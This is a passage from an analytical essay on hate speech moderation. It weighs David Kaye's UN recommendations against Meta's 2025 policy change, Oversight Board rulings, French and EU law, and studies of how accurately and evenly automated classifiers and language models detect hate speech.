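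Benesch is less sceptical. She wants companies to comply with human rights law rather than merely respect it, but argues that somebody must first work out which provisions suit them. For example, the Covenant lets governments restrict speech to protect national security, but a company has no national security to protect. Kaye had dealt with that example by telling companies to leave such threats to the state. A company's ordinary commercial choices are harder to deal with, because neither profit nor the character of a service is among the Covenant's grounds for restricting speech. Between April and June 2020 Facebook took down 35.7 million items for showing adult nudity, and Douek notes that human rights law would protect most material of this kind from a government ban. Benesch answers that the Covenant mostly lays down a process for making rules and does not dictate which speech to restrict,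 so platforms can follow it and still have different rules. Her answer makes the law workable for companies but concedes much of Douek's point.

Brenda Dvoskin, also a legal scholar, objects that the project shifts power over online speech to human rights experts. One of her examples, which Douek discusses, is upload filters. The European Union's highest court held in October 2019 that European law permits such filters in certain cases and may require them, whereas the American Convention on Human Rights forbids censorship before publication. The UN Human Rights Committee had not ruled on the question, so a company that wanted to follow "human rights law" needed a specialist to choose between the two positions, and users had no say in who that specialist was. Kaye's advice that the communities most affected should help interpret context partly addresses this concern. Douek would go further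 and involve institutions with some democratic mandate. She doubts that the Oversight Board can fill that role, since Facebook created it.

Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, defends the UN standards, arguing that they protect more speech than the companies' own rules do. She is right if companies apply the standards as strictly as a criminal court should. Under that reading, the Knin cartoon would have stayed on Facebook, and many people would see that as an argument against the standards. Most of the Board's members have not accepted such a strict reading, and the disagreement became public in 2025.

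### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech policy and renamed it the Hateful Conduct policy. The company said it wanted to leave room for the calls for exclusion and insulting language that people sometimes use when they discuss politics or religion, including immigration. Users may now call gay and transgender people mentally ill and say that most migrants are thieves, though they still may not call most migrants rapists or violent criminals. Meta planned to focus its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, and to rely more on users' reports for the rest.

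Some of these changes brought the content of Meta's rules closer to the rules that bind governments. Saying that most migrants are thieves declares a prejudice, and Kaye had written that human rights law would often not support any restriction on such declarations. Meta departed more clearly from his advice to assess changes and consult the groups at risk. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants*, its ruling of 23 April 2025, the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and had not said publicly what human rights checks it had made, if any.

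The ruling concerned two posts from the weeks before the European elections of June 2024. The Polish party alliance Confederation posted a meme of Prime Minister Donald Tusk with a Black man coming up behind him. The text called the man a "murzyn", a word that the main Polish dictionaries now recognise as offensive. A German page posted a picture, probably AI-generated, of a blonde woman holding up her hand, with text saying that Germany needed no more "gang rape specialists".

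Meta left both posts up. It did not classify the Polish word as a slur. It found it unclear whether the German post meant most immigrants or only some, and it instructed moderators to leave such posts up. In the Swedish case, Meta had said that moderators did the opposite by default, removing a statement about a group's behaviour unless the user made clear that it applied to only some of the group.

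The majority of the Oversight Board wanted both posts removed. It drew on the six Rabat factors and pointed to vigilante patrols against foreigners in Poland, rising crimes against migrants in Germany, and the Polish party's ability to influence its supporters. It also gave weight to objections from Black-led groups in Poland to the word "murzyn", the kind of consultation Kaye had recommended. The majority did not find that violence was imminent, but argued that a platform works in real time with incomplete information and would act too late to prevent harm if it waited until violence was imminent.

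The minority answered that the idea of cumulative harm was too loose to meet even basic requirements of causation, and that neither post called for anything beyond voting and debate. The majority's own evidence gives the minority some support. Meta had begun to warn users when a post might break its rules, and over 12 weeks in 2023, users who got the warning deleted the post themselves more than 20% of the time. The majority wanted more such prompts, but it dismissed labels, warning screens and reduced circulation in a single sentence, with no comparable figures.

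The Board asked Meta to identify how the January changes might harm immigrants, reduce those risks and report on its progress every six months. It also recommended that Meta add "murzyn" to its list of Polish slurs, consult affected groups when it reviews such lists, and presume that an attack on a group refers to most of its members unless the post clearly indicates otherwise. Meta was free to refuse all of these recommendations. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, a figure that includes refusals. The report does not mention the recommendations on the January changes.

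A later case suggests that Meta had not adopted the new presumption. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video of a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta argued that the video accused only some refugees, much as it had argued about the German post. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, published on 17 September 2026, the majority held that the video accused refugees as a whole and told Meta to remove it. A minority thought the video instead attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

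### French and European law

French lawmakers went beyond the supervisory model Kaye preferred. In May 2020 parliament passed a law, named after its sponsor Laetitia Avia, that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech after a user reported it, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each failure. On 18 June the Constitutional Council struck down this obligation. It objected that platforms would be tempted to delete whatever users reported, because no judge would be involved before the deadline, platforms would have to assess every report however many they received, and they would face a penalty from the first mistake. Kaye had made similar criticisms of short deadlines, but the Council based its decision on the French constitution's guarantee of free expression, which dates from 1789.

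The European Union supervises platforms under its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Germany repealed most of its Network Enforcement Act that May to make way for it. The EU act comes closest to paragraph 57 of Kaye's report, which covers disclosure. Platforms must explain their moderation rules, give reasons to users whose posts they restrict, and, unless they are small, send those reasons to a public database. Users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how they contribute to the spread of illegal content and affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

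The act sets no fixed deadline for removing hate speech and bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. Under a voluntary code that the Commission linked to the act in January 2025, companies aim to review within 24 hours at least two-thirds of the hate speech notices from designated monitoring groups.

The EU's Digital Services Act falls short of what Kaye asked on two points. He wanted governments to define prohibited speech strictly, but the act does not define hate speech and treats as illegal whatever EU law or a member state's law makes illegal. Speech that breaks a national ban on insulting religion can therefore count as illegal, even though Kaye thought no state may have such a ban. He also wanted only courts to impose liability on platforms. Under the act, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it fails to act promptly on a private person's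 notice that is precise enough to make the illegality plain without detailed legal examination. If a post about migrants breaks German criminal law, Meta must deal with a valid notice about it in Germany, even if the looser rules it adopted in January 2025 allow the post.

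## Automated detection, context and error from 2019 to 2026

Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software does most of the first sorting. A company's hate speech rules achieve little if the software misses the posts they cover. The largest companies use classifiers, programs that assign a post to a category such as hateful or not hateful. Kaye wrote in 2019 that these had "perhaps only intermittent success" and that automated systems were "notoriously bad at evaluating context". He cited only his own 2018 report on artificial intelligence for the claim about context, and no source for the claim about success.

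Kaye objected most strongly to upload filters, which block a post before anyone can see it. In paragraph 34 he calls them a form of censorship before publication that reverses the burden of proof. Normally a government has to justify a restriction, but a user blocked by a filter has to argue for a post that never appeared. This legal objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate filter.

In October 2019, the EU's highest court allowed some filters in a case against Facebook, but it did not answer this question either. According to a post from Stanford CIS (2019), an internet law centre, the court interpreted the EU's e-commerce directive but did not discuss the fundamental rights that lawmakers and national judges must also apply.

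Kaye also thought that filters could not handle the everyday language people use to express hatred. His source, *Mixed Messages* by Duarte, Llanso and Loup (2018), reviews earlier research and concludes that software had little ability to work out what people mean or intend. CDT, the American advocacy group that published the paper, adds in its summary that classifiers work best on text like their training data and need a clear definition of what to detect. That was a fair account of the technology at the time.

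Kaye claimed that filters do most harm to historically underrepresented communities, and there was better evidence for this than he cited. His only source is a white paper by the lawyer Daphne Keller, which her *Filtering Facebook* (2019) describes as an analysis of a legal opinion in the same Facebook case. The CDT review, which he had just cited on another point, warned that classifiers would probably be less accurate for minorities who are scarce in the training data. Researchers at the University of Washington had also measured the problem. The university's Allen School (2019) reported on 9 October 2019, the date on Kaye's report, that a detection tool had wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English in one collection, against 9% of those in general American English. The figures were 26% and 5% in a second collection.

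### Choosing between errors

A classifier usually gives each post a score, and the system acts on every post that scores above a threshold set by the company. Suppose that 1,000 of every 1,000,000 posts are hateful, and that at a low threshold the system catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 hateful posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

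| Threshold | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

At the high threshold, the company avoids wrongly flagging thousands of users but leaves half the hateful posts online. Recall is the share of hateful posts that a system catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

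Douek argues that human rights law offers little help with this choice. A court asks whether one restriction on one person was necessary and proportionate, whereas a company setting a threshold decides in advance roughly how many people it will wrong, and in which way, without knowing who they are. Kaye's argument about the burden of proof suggests leaving doubtful posts up, but his account of Myanmar shows what can happen when a platform leaves up too much. He asks companies to consider both kinds of harm but doesn't say how many wrongful removals would be acceptable to stop one hateful post. He probably couldn't have, since the answer depends on the post and on what the company does about it. A wrongly applied warning label harms the user much less than a wrongful ban.

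### Which Rabat factors a post can show

In paragraph 50, Kaye makes his boldest claim about the technology, which is that "artificial intelligence alone" cannot recognise coded incitement, evaluate a speaker's intent, consider the speaker and audience, or assess whether the circumstances make violence likely. He cites no source for this. Much of the difficulty is a lack of information, which a moderator who sees only the post would also face.

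Content and form are visible in the post, but judging even these can require local knowledge, as the Knin cartoon showed. A platform has better evidence of extent than most courts because it records every view and share, though these records don't show whether the audience could act on the message. It also has some evidence about the speaker, such as past posts and follower count, but it may not know that an account with 300 followers belongs to a mayor.

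Intent is harder for software to judge. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a peer-reviewed survey, finds that current methods cannot reliably infer intent from a short text, particularly without context. In one of its examples, a classifier labels a joke about killing someone if they leave the dishes again as threatening. The survey recommends giving systems the surrounding conversation and the user's history, and asking people their purpose when they post. Context and the likelihood of violence depend mostly on events outside the post, such as whether townspeople have attacked the targeted group before. Software can now search for such facts, but only if someone has recorded them, and estimating the chance of violence is difficult for anyone.

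Adding facts about the speaker can also make the result worse. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested four large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, by adding explicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity, or implicit ones such as dialect, to English text. The additions changed some of the models' verdicts, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models were more consistent. A court applying the Rabat test considers the speaker's standing with the audience, and ethnicity is no substitute for that.

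### Tests of newer systems

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez and colleagues showed that models can perform equally well on average yet disagree about the same post just because their training began from different random numbers. A small technical choice can therefore decide whether a post stays up. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes compared seven commercial systems using more than 1.3 million sentences. Each hateful sentence combined one of 125 groups with one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to act. The set also included positive and neutral sentences for comparison.

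For hateful sentences, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for a moderation tool from the French company Mistral. For attacks on "woke people", Mistral's tool averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417. Scores from different systems are not strictly comparable, and a system that gives low scores can still flag a post if its threshold is low. But the systems' yes-or-no decisions also differed, and the score at which a general-purpose model classified a sentence as hateful varied from group to group.

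Some of this disagreement concerned policy. For sentences that praised Black people but used a severe slur for them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Kaye had let companies decide whether to ban slurs, provided they explained their decisions. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so each system applied its own. A company that buys such a system without specifying its own rules therefore adopts another firm's unexplained policy. The experiment doesn't show how far a precise written rule would have reduced the disagreement, and its artificial English sentences contain little of the slang and allusion found on real platforms.

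Newer models detect hate speech fairly well in sets of texts where about half are hateful. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label machine-written texts that people had already labelled. Its labels matched the human ones on 86.4% of the texts, and on 87.6% of a separate sample of 900. Overall, it was about as good as the best specialised detector from the earlier study. It was least accurate on texts about Asian, Black and non-binary people and most accurate on texts about Christians, so the unevenness that worried Kaye remained. It also labelled about 18% of the harmless texts as hateful. The error rate on ordinary posts should be much lower, because these texts were unusually tricky, many of them coming from prompts designed to draw out abuse.

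Detectors perform much worse on ordinary posts, where hate speech is rare. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from one day, 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each tweet. They scored publicly available detectors by average precision, which summarises how precise a system is across all thresholds. The average score was 87.2% on a set of standard test sentences, 40% on academic collections and 9.4% on the random tweets. Random guessing would have scored about 0.7%, the share of tweets that were hateful, so the detectors did better than chance but far worse than the usual tests suggested. They did worst in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) notes that the Perspective API, a widely used tool, does not support Urdu.

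The language models in *HateDay* were small ones from 2024. A larger audit, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), included OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.1. It covered 540,000 tweets from the same day, of which only 0.29% were hateful on average across the languages. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones, and no other system did well on both counts. The most common mistake was to confuse insults and swearing with attacks on a protected group. Systems also flagged people who quoted hatred to discuss it, although Kaye had wanted such people protected.

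The same systems were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so the software is useful for deciding which tweets people should review first.

Kaye's doubts about machines' ability to understand language are now out of date. He described classifiers that worked from "specific words", whereas a language model can respond to a whole sentence and needs no collection of labelled examples. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that such models are more sensitive to context, but that their criteria differ and their biases persist. None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026, which may well separate insults from hatred more reliably than GPT-5.1. However, even the human labellers agreed only moderately on borderline tweets. Kaye's insistence on looking beyond the words still holds, because even a stronger model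 needs facts about the speaker and the town that the text does not contain.

### Meta and the monkey emojis

Since its policy change of January 2025, Meta has mostly stopped removing hateful conduct that only its own systems have found. It waits for a report from a user or from an organisation it calls a trusted partner, with exceptions for countries in crisis and particular high-risk trends. Meta described this policy to the Oversight Board in the cases decided in *Emojis Targeting Black People* (10 February 2026). It said that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals, which means that it preferred missing some violations to removing permitted posts.

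A classifier's flags can be more reliable when it checks only posts that users have reported. If users report 1,000 posts and 100 of them are hateful, the invented system above, at its low threshold, would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9, so 91% of its flags would be right instead of 8%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the harmless posts that people report tend to be harder to classify. Hatred shared among people who approve of it may also never be reported, and targets of abuse have to do more of the searching themselves.

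Reports did not help much in the two emoji cases. In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film clip in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Captions in the clip labelled the men Barcelona and Real Madrid and referred to boys rising in Brazilian football, and the post's own caption was a monkey emoji. In the other case, an Instagram user in Ireland had condemned a racist incident in the street, and someone commented that they looked forward to "glorious fun" with all the monkeys, using the monkey emoji to refer to Black people.

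Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment. Meta's classifiers had already detected both, but one classified the Brazilian post as harmless and another could not confidently identify the Irish comment as English. A fault sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. When users appealed, human reviewers left both up after reviewing them. Meta removed them only after the Board took the cases.

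Research by the Oversight Board shows why a simple ban on the emoji would not work. The Board examined the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on each platform over a year. Most accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users meant the emoji as an insult, some were condemning racism, and others appeared to be Black people joking about themselves. A system therefore has to consider the whole post and, in the Irish case, the video above it.

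The Board held that both posts broke Meta's rule against comparing Black people to apes, and that removal was necessary and proportionate. It went further than in the Knin case by finding that the Brazilian post incited "likely and imminent" discrimination. It cited the post's 22,000 views and a long record of racism in football, which show that such abuse is common but hardly show that this clip was about to cause more. The removal is easier to defend on the Knin reasoning, which did not require imminent harm.

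The Board asked Meta to audit the data that trains its classifiers, and to keep adding examples of hateful emojis in all languages. It also asked Meta to coordinate its measures against hateful campaigns and to watch for hateful emojis around large sporting events, such as the 2026 World Cup. Meta replied on 10 April 2026 in an update to its page *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). It promised to carry out the first and last recommendations in full and said it already did what the other required.

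Meta made a weak promise about its training data. The Board wanted detailed results from a first audit. Meta answered that the data already included emojis and that it generally updated the data daily, and said only that it would consider how to share "relevant insights" confidentially. For the World Cup, it said it might search for hateful comments before anyone reported them, a limited return to the practice it had dropped in 2025.

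Meta had also begun to use large language models. It told the Board that it uses them to recheck posts, mainly those already flagged for removal. Used this way, they can prevent the removal of a harmless post but cannot find a hateful one that the classifier has missed. They played no part in the emoji cases. By April 2026 Meta was describing a broader role for "more advanced AI", which it expected to keep up better with slang, code words and the changing meanings of emojis. This AI would work alongside classifiers and human review "for the time being", and some of its decisions would be used to train the classifiers. The classifiers could then reproduce its mistakes, so outsiders would need separate error rates for each system. Meta has said only that its published figures will include the new system's work.

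### Human review at scale

Kaye recommended a human in the loop in paragraph 58(d), and he meant more than a person approving the software's choice. He wrote in paragraph 50 that human evaluation must go beyond checking whether particular words fit a category, and must draw on "real learning from the communities" where the hatred circulates. Meta used human reviewers in the emoji cases, but their review fell well short of what Kaye meant, even though Meta had instructed them to consider the full context and its guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison.

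The volume of posts makes careful review labor-intensive. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public detectors would require people to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. At 30 seconds each, this would fill more than 5,000 eight-hour shifts every day, and reviewers would need more than 30 seconds to learn context such as whether a village has a history of violence.

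The results of the 2026 audit are more hopeful because Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators start with the tweets that software ranks highest for predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this would have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained almost unmoderated. Preventing 80% of the engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, assuming wages of 20 dollars an hour. The researchers conclude that hatred persists because of how companies spend their money, not because moderation is technically impossible.

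Twitter's actions support them. Five months after the day they sampled, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed violent ones no more often than others. It removed scams much more often, at a rate 29 percentage points higher than for neutral tweets.

However, the estimate covers reviewers' time and seems to assume that a moderator will recognise a hateful tweet. Meta's reviewers repeatedly failed to recognise the Knin cartoon as hateful. Kaye wanted the largest companies to pay for reviewers who know the language and the local codes, and to share their tools with smaller companies and markets. Software that ranks posts well could make this affordable by giving such reviewers fewer decisions and more time for each. Kaye's list of milder measures allows a company to slow the spread of a doubtful post while they investigate. The company would still have to find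 these reviewers, because a better classifier does not help if the person reviewing the post cannot read it.
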